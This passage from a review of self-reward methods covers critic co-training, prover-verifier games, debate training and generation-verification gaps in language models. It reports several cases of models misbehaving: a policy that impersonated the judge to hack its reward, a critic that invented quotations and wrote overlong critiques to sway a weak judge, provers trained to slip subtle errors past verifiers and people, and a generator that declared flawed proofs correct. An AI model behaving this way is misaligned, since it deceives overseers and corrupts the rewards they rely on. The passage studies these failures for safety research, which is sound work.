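| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Co-trained critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

A frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic on average and much worse on the science tasks. On a 7-billion-parameter model, co-training also beat GRPO, 79.0 to 74.1.

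This is good evidence for training the critic, but less direct evidence for staleness. The frozen critic seems to have been the starting model, with no training as a critic for these tasks, so it may have been poor from the beginning. A critic trained on early attempts and then frozen would be a better test. The training curves give slight support for staleness, because on the shopping tasks the run with the frozen critic did well early and then slowed, as we would expect if the critic had become stale.

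The co-trained critic's comments also changed as the policy improved. On shopping tasks, general advice fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, while comments on specific errors rose from 13% to 42%. Late in the run, a second attempt raised the average score by 7.5 points with a critique and by 0.2 points without one, so retrying alone does not explain the larger gain. Training took 11% to 25% longer than ordinary GRPO.

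The task environment supplies the score used to grade both models, for example by checking whether the agent bought a product that met the request. The critic is prompted to treat that score as correct and final. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the score is biased or incomplete, the critic may learn to exploit those flaws and pass the problem on to the policy. The policy and critic share a goal in this method, unlike in methods that train the critic against an opponent that tries to deceive it.

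### A critic for writing

Creative writing has no such environment. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (August 2026) tried to train a critic for it alongside the policy, which they call the "actor". They first found that a better critique does not always help. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the same policy did not follow them more closely on average.

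A good critique can ask for more than the policy can do. In one example, a martial-arts story built around calligraphy, a critic with 8 billion parameters suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor, and the policy did most of this. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue. The judge scored the larger critic's critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the policy carried out only isolated parts of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's.

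Kim and colleagues therefore reward the critic with a score for the whole exchange, called TAIScore. A fixed judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed the critique, whether that aspect improved, and whether the text still follows the prompt, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The critic writes four critiques per draft, and GRPO compares their scores. The researchers train the policy with DPO on pairs in which the judge preferred the revision to the first draft, so that the policy learns to write the better version without a critique. In the co-trained version, the critic and policy take turns training for three rounds.

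The table gives scores on WritingBench after training Qwen3-8B with each kind of critic.

| Critic used to make the training pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 72.33 |
| Frozen gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for critique quality alone | 75.18 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for a better revision alone | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 |
| 8B critic, rewarded with TAIScore and co-trained | 76.72 |

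The frozen critic already provided about 70% of the total gain. Changing the reward from a better revision to TAIScore added a third of a point, and co-training added another 0.76. But the co-trained policy learned in three rounds, each with fresh drafts, while the others learned in one, so some of the 0.76 may come from the repeated rounds and not from a more up-to-date critic. Three rounds with a trained but frozen critic would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include that run.

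The content of the critiques mattered. Before any training of the policy, revising a draft with the critique written for it raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising without a critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique of a different draft. It also mattered how well the critic fit the policy. When the researchers paired the 8B model with a critic trained to help a smaller Qwen model, the score was 75.08, lower than with the untrained 120B critic.

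The method depends on gpt-oss-120B judging well, because it grades the critic and also selects the policy's training pairs. To check its judgments, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 exchanges of the same kind. The two judges shared a top choice on 89.5% of prompts and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither called a tie. Two models can agree because they have the same bias, so the human test is more convincing, although it used only 50 prompts and three student raters. A majority of the raters preferred the co-trained policy on 36 prompts and the policy trained in a single round on 5.

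### A critic of research ideas as the reward

In some fields an outside check exists but takes a lot of resources. In machine learning, for example, a researcher usually has to train and test a model to find out whether a change to a method improves it. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) trained critics to predict the result from a description of the idea, then used them to reward a policy that proposes ideas.

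The critic compares a proposed change with the current solution and predicts whether it will improve the result, leave it the same or make it worse. The training labels came from about 26,000 real runs. Training began with critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro whose verdicts matched the labels, then continued with GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On about 1,500 further examples, the 9-billion-parameter critic was correct 60.7% of the time, the 35-billion-parameter critic 63.3% and Gemini 46.6%.

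These critics had to compare the two solutions on a fixed list of criteria for the task before deciding. With this requirement, reinforcement learning raised the 9B critic's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%. Without it, accuracy fell from 54.6% to 40.3% as the critic's analyses became shorter and more superficial.

A critic that is wrong more than a third of the time would be a risky reward by itself, so Bai, Zhang and colleagues have it judge each idea 16 times to measure its uncertainty. If at most three verdicts differ from the majority, the majority verdict becomes the reward. Otherwise, they run a real test of the idea. Only 36.3% of ideas needed one, so 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The resulting 9B policy scored 25.21 on a benchmark of research tasks, compared with 19.57 for a policy trained with a real test of every idea. For the 35B policy, the scores were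 24.55 and 19.29. Both methods had the same number of real tests, but the comparison doesn't count the computation used to run the critic.

This critic's judgments are checked against the results of real runs, which are also used to settle uncertain cases while the policy trains. The remaining danger is that the critic is wrong with high confidence. On the benchmark, a similar threshold caught about 70% of the critic's errors, and the other 30% would reach the policy as rewards. The critic was frozen during policy training, so it could also become less accurate if the policy moved to kinds of ideas that the critic confidently misjudges.

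Updating the critic does not always help. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept training it during a search for better solutions, with Gemini proposing the ideas. Updates based only on whether the critic's verdicts were correct improved the final solution in four of eight comparisons. As the current solution gets better, fewer changes improve it, so a critic can become more accurate by predicting failure more often. This doesn't help find the next good idea. In another kind of update, a copy of the critic that could see the real scores guided the critic's reasoning word by word, and the final solution improved in all eight comparisons.

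The policy in this work receives only a verdict of +1 or −1, as it would from any other judge, and not the critique itself. The critique therefore helps by making the verdict more accurate, not by indicating what the policy should change.

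## The case for making writer and critic compete

If a frozen critic overrates some kind of wrong answer, the writer can keep producing it until training ends. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against fixed reasoning judges earned high scores with adversarial outputs, which also scored well on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The paper suggests adversarial training as one way to make judges more robust. In this kind of training, the critic learns from the answers that fooled it, which repairs each weakness the writer finds. The writer then has to find another weakness or give better answers.

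Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two networks in competition. One generates images, and the other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is real or generated. They train in alternation, so each has to keep up with the other. Text differs in two ways. First, an image can change by tiny amounts, so the discriminator's gradient can pass straight into the generator, but text consists of separate tokens drawn at random. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that no gradient passes through that step, so they train the writer by reinforcement learning instead. Second, a GAN's developers know which images are real because they supplied them, but they can't label an answer as correct just by knowing where it came from.

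### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong. The aim is to make solutions legible, meaning that a weaker reader can check them.

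Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds. A Bradley-Terry loss teaches it to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains with PPO in both roles against this verifier.
3. The new solutions join the mixture for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights every round, so any improvement in the verifier comes from the new examples.

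The prover's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The helpful role calls for correct solutions and the sneaky role for wrong ones. Suppose four solutions score 3, 2, 0 and −1, so that $V'$ is 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the helpful prover's rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1, and the sneaky prover's are 2, −1, −1 and −1. An answer key determines which solutions are right, so a convincing error earns no positive reward in the helpful role.

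In theory, the game can reach a stable outcome in which the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no sneaky prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong one. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, so it doesn't guarantee this outcome for real neural networks.

### Solutions that people can check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

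Over the rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors got better at judging its solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original prover, which solved far fewer problems. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, at about 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

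The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate provers solely to fool it. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained exploitable until round 4, while one with a hundredth withstood 8,000 steps of the attacking provers' training in every round after the first.

The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. This comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, but it suggests that training a prover to fool a small model also makes it better at fooling people.

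The game worked only with some pairings of prover and verifier. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the prover was weak. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, the game would work poorly between a model and its own copy.

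The reward formula also mattered. One variant gave the same penalty to every solution that did not suit the prover's role, however convincing it was. With this variant, the sneaky prover succeeded sooner instead of later in the early rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

Kim and Lee avoid the accuracy loss by splitting the prover in two. They train a solver only for correctness, and a separate translator rewrites its solution into a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The translator plays the sneaky role. With Llama-2-7b-chat, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. Their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low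 score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Planting errors for a critic to find

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Self-Play Critic, applies the contest to single steps of a solution. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play against each other. One, the sneaky generator, takes a correct step from another model's solution and plants an error in it. In one example, the solution converts the binary number 1011001 to base 4, and the generator changes the correct result, 1121, to 11121. The other copy, the critic, then judges whether the step is correct and explains why. If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the generator earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

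An altered step is not always wrong, so a third model, the solver, continues the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step enters the contest only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. Chen and colleagues found that training did not teach the generator to introduce real errors when they stopped penalising it for steps that failed this test. Only 12.1% of its alterations then made the solver fail, compared with 25.4% with the penalty.

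Fine-tuning on examples filtered with human labels raised the critic's score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct and incorrect steps, from 62.8% to 70.8%. The contest then raised it to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two, a slightly smaller gain. On DeltaBench, a similar test with longer reasoning, the critic's average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it accepted more correct steps. The share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

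Chen and colleagues also found that a one-sided contest can make the critic worse. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. Training on data from that match lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. They got the 77.7% score by matching the new generator against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

The trained critic also helped other models solve problems by rejecting bad steps as the models wrote them. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 78.0% to 83.0%. The researchers did not use the critic as a reward for training a policy.

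*RLAC* (2025) trains the writer against a critic on factual text and code. The critic names the criterion that an answer is most likely to fail, and an outside check determines whether the answer fails it. Both models learn from the result. Checking one well-chosen criterion takes much less work than checking them all.

### Two rivals and an answer checker

In *Agon* (Beliaev, 2026), both competitors solve the problem. They are two small sets of added weights on the same frozen base model. One, the drafter, writes a solution. The other, the challenger, reads a summary that omits the final answer, then writes its own solution. The two swap roles at every training step. An answer checker, or a set of tests for code, decides whether each solution is correct.

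Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the challenger's reward is

$$R = 2\,c_b + c_b\,(1 - c_a)$$

Here $c_b$ is 1 if the challenger is correct and 0 if not, and $c_a$ is the same for the draft. The challenger earns 3 for a correct answer if the draft was wrong, 2 if the draft was also correct, and nothing for a wrong answer. Beliaev also tried adding the difference $c_b - c_a$ instead. This barely helped, because the challenger cannot change whether the draft was correct and so learns nothing from subtracting $c_a$.

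The table gives accuracy on 300 hard maths problems with Qwen3-0.6B.

| Training | Passes per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23 |
| GRPO | 1 | 30 |
| GRPO, with the model revising its own answer | 2 | 35 |
| Two models, no bonus for beating the draft | 2 | 46 |
| Agon | 2 | 61 |

Agon's lead over the version without the bonus is well above the sampling error of about 5.5 points. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Beliaev chose the better order for the two models after seeing the test results. With the larger Qwen3-4B, Agon's lead over one-pass GRPO was smaller, at 71% to 59%.

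It is doubtful that competition explains the gain. Beliaev describes the challenger as an implicit grader of the draft's reasoning, but the drafter is rewarded only for its own correctness and format, and is not penalized when the challenger beats it. The challenger gets a bonus for succeeding where the draft failed, but neither model is rewarded for making the other fail, unlike a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for fooling the verifier. Beliaev acknowledges that the bonus may work simply by giving more weight to correct answers in difficult cases, and that the experiments do not distinguish this effect from competition.

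### Debate as a training game

All the contests so far rely on answers that a program can check, whereas debate is meant for questions where no such check exists. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents receive a question, give answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning.

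The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one agent claims that a 200-page contract contains no penalty clause. The other can point to the clause on page 140, and the judge needs to read only that page. If refuting a lie is always this easy, liars lose the debate, so both agents do best by telling the truth. By analogy with complexity theory, a judge with limited time could then settle questions far too hard to work through alone, because the debaters would direct the judge to the one point on which the answer depends.

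*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether this assumption holds outside easily checked facts, and whether human judges can be fair when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. A false argument can also be so long and tangled that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw.

An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that practice at debating made the judge more accurate on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters had to argue for assigned answers, which were correct half the time, so the experiment did not test whether debate improves a model's own answers.

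### Debate training in 2026

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model produces a solution as the writer and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. A weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The writer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's is $1 - r$, so six votes for the writer give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

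Without a critic, the writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% through training it did so almost every time. With the critic, that behaviour did not appear late in training, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with an answer key as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, since developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

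In preliminary experiments, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, which supports the case for training the writer and critic together. But this training does not improve the judge, which stays fixed. The critic can at most point out errors that the judge would otherwise miss, and it can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will probably teach a model to exploit the judge.

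The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the writer rebut the critic kept the judge more reliable and improved accuracy.

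Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although one trained to give the verdict directly did well. So a critic could learn to recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. Kenton and colleagues report that the writer became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse.

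### Can the judge tell who won?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without training any debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy did not improve.

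The gain is real, but people still score only slightly above the 50% they would get by guessing. A debater rewarded by such judges would often win with the false statement. Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help, because they can share the same errors. When similar model judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels, but even there, no way of combining model judges significantly improved the group's accuracy.

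### Pairs ordered by how they were made

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to train the judge without asking anyone which answer is better. A Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them and a Judge model scores the answers. The Solver's reward is the Judge's score. The Challenger's reward is 1 minus the Solver's average score, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks, so it learns to write tasks that the Solver handles badly.

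The Judge then trains on two kinds of answer pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss:

- **Different roles:** The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer.
- **Different methods:** The Challenger splits a task into simpler parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

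The labels come from how the answers were produced, so the Judge is not trained on its own judgments. The table compares average benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B-Base under this method and under a version that freezes the Judge.

| Training | Tasks with a check | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Co-trained Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a frozen Judge matched the full method for about three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method was still improving after ten. The benefit was much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the full method raised the open-ended score only from 17.0 to 17.3. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks, so those scores may reflect preferences the graders share with the Judge.

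The labels were often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9% of the labels based on roles but only 21.1% of those based on methods, because the Solver was not yet good enough at the simpler parts. The Judge trained on equal numbers of each, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of its training labels. Agreement with the labels based on methods passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while agreement with those based on roles fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder. Training still worked despite the early errors, possibly because the Judge began as an existing reward model and was already good. "Zero data" therefore describes only the training loop.

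Even if the labels are correct, the Judge might learn to recognise the Solver's style instead of better answers, much as Kirchner and colleagues suspected of their verifier. Results on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, give some evidence against this. The Judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds, and it improved most on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

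## Whether judging is easier than answering, and when an outside check is needed

Every form of self-reward assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. This should hold for integration. A model looking for a function whose derivative is $xe^x$ has to choose a technique and may try several that fail, but it can check the answer $(x-1)e^x$ just by differentiating. The product rule gives $e^x + (x-1)e^x = xe^x$.

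When the task is to recall a fact, judging an answer may not be easier than giving one. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle and is then asked whether that year is right, it seems to rely on the same faulty memory. Much of the disagreement over self-reward is about whether the work people want models to do is more often like this or like tasks where judging is easier.

### Measuring the gap

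Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the assumption into something researchers can measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of a model $f$'s answers, such as the share that are correct. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a weight $w$ changes the answers' probabilities according to their scores, for example by keeping those above a threshold and dropping the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

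$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In self-reward, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 correct and 12 wrong. About 73% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 40% of all answers, a gap of about 33 percentage points. If the judge accepted half of each kind, the gap would be zero.

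With a filter like this, the gap is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. The judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the model it judges. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same judge would still raise accuracy to 98.7%, even though only 80% of its verdicts are right. One round of selection therefore doesn't require judging to be easier than answering. A long training run is more demanding, because the policy can move towards wrong answers that the judge accepts.

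Song and colleagues measured the gap on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families before any assistant training, using 128 answers per question. On GSM8K and MATH maths problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The smallest models mostly had no gap, even though they solved some of the problems.

The table shows results for trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. The trivia gaps come from the more favourable of two thresholds.

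| Qwen2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the argument about faulty memory. The Sudoku results are more surprising. Only the largest models benefited, even though checking a completed grid just means looking for repeated digits. A check that is easy in principle helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of maths checking in pretraining but little Sudoku checking.

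Repeating the selection and retraining on GSM8K shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because the judge had been rejecting rare correct answers.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. The models consistently learned to verify facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models also kept the ability to verify the earlier facts longer than the ability to state them.

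OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar pattern on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time when asked directly. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

These results are compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied most of the wrong answers in their study. In self-reward, the judge has to reject wrong answers that the same model produced and presumably found plausible.

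Davidson and colleagues also trained models on updated versions of facts the models had already learned. The models then gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. If such a model judged its own answers, it would reward outdated ones.

### When judge and answerer share a mistake

Models that are better at answering questions are mostly better at judging answers too, so a model can't be assumed to be a good judge of problems it can't solve. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of other models on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. A model's accuracy as a judge correlated strongly with its accuracy at the task, at 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code.

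Strong models did worst as judges where their own answers were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and the other model got it right, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. The test is a little harsher than self-reward, in which a model compares several of its own attempts rather than judging its preferred answer against another model's. Still, a model seems least reliable as its own judge on the questions it has most to learn from.

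### Self-improvement as sharpening

A model that trains only on its own judgements can't gain information it didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still make hidden knowledge easier to use. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable. They describe self-improvement as sharpening, which does this search during training so that the model later gives its most probable answer directly. For a reward equal to the log-probability of the answer, they prove a lower limit on how many samples this takes in the worst case. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to $\kappa_0$, the measure of the starting model's uncertainty that also appears in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. If the model's most probable answer always has a probability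 of 1% instead of 20%, the limit is about 20 times as high.

The limit applies to methods that only sample from the starting model and read off probabilities. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this limit, and methods that actively explore can sometimes do better. As with the other sharpening theorems, the favoured answer may be incorrect. The evidence that sharpening helps comes from experiments, in which choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most likely token at each step.

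### Asking a model to think again

A simple test of self-judgement is to ask a model to reconsider its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a model that improves after seeing outside feedback, such as search results or error messages, has not shown that it can recognise its own mistakes.

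Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the test on 29 open models, including several trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The change in accuracy depends on three quantities:

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,R - a\,H$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers that were right before revision, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrected, and $H$ is the share of right answers that revision made wrong.

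When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers on GSM8K, it fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones. Only 17.4% had been right to begin with, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. At the same two rates, a model that started above 65% would have lost accuracy by revising, because it would have had more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

The reasoning models in the study spoiled fewer answers, but revision did not always raise their accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, raising its accuracy from about 80% to 86%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. Many of its reasoning traces hit the length limit, so it may have done better with a higher one. The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, but whether revision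 without feedback helps still depends on the model and the task.

Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model, and suggests that the stronger model's errors lie deeper in its reasoning.

A model can recover from an error without writing a criticism that training could use. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning about GSM8K problems. DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right final answer but left the error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

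### Checks that don't weaken

A fixed model judge gets worse, in effect, as the answering model improves, whereas a compiler or proof checker doesn't. Song and colleagues found that the judge's gap shrinks as the answering model grows stronger, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. In He and colleagues' experiments, confidence rewards eventually collapsed, while verdicts that depended on arithmetic kept helping.

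A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, so a persuasive style can't get an invalid step accepted. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers, and training could raise that share. A sound checker accepts no wrong answers, however much the policy changes. This is the main reason to prefer an outside check wherever one exists.

Outside checks also have limits. A set of tests can miss a bug, and a proof checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, which may not be the one someone meant to prove. Someone also has to supply the problems, and often the answers.

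### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to supply problems. One model both proposes programming tasks and solves them, and running the code in Python provides the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

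To propose a task of the first two kinds, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them. The task counts only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice. That output is then the basis for checking solutions. The reward for proposing a task depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of several attempts in which the model solves it:

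$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. A task that the model always or never solves earns nothing, because the model would learn little from it. For solving, the model gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

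The loop started with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its maths average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although every training task was about code. Larger models gained more, with overall averages up by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2. Random rewards can also raise some models' maths scores, so part of the improvement may come from abilities the Qwen models already had.

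Python ensures that the answers are right, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth learning from. The proposer's reward doesn't ensure this either, because it measures only how hard a task is for the current model.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained judge of proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language fall between the two kinds of task. An ordinary program can't check them, but mathematicians can usually agree on whether they are valid. An answer key is little help, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning and many problems don't ask for a number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained models to do the checking:

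1. Mathematical experts score a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learns to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the prediction is $s'$, the reward is $1 - |s' - s|$.
2. The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented fault. Experts therefore also rate the verifier's criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict their ratings. The researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.
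3. A proof generator, which starts from the verifier's weights, writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof. The verifier scores the proof, and the generator earns an additional reward for assessing it honestly.
4. As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find. The system runs the verifier many times on each new proof and has the meta-verifier review every reported fault. If enough of the harshest analyses survive, the proof gets their score. If no fault survives, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. The labelled proofs become training data for the next verifier.

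The generator needed the honesty reward because it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

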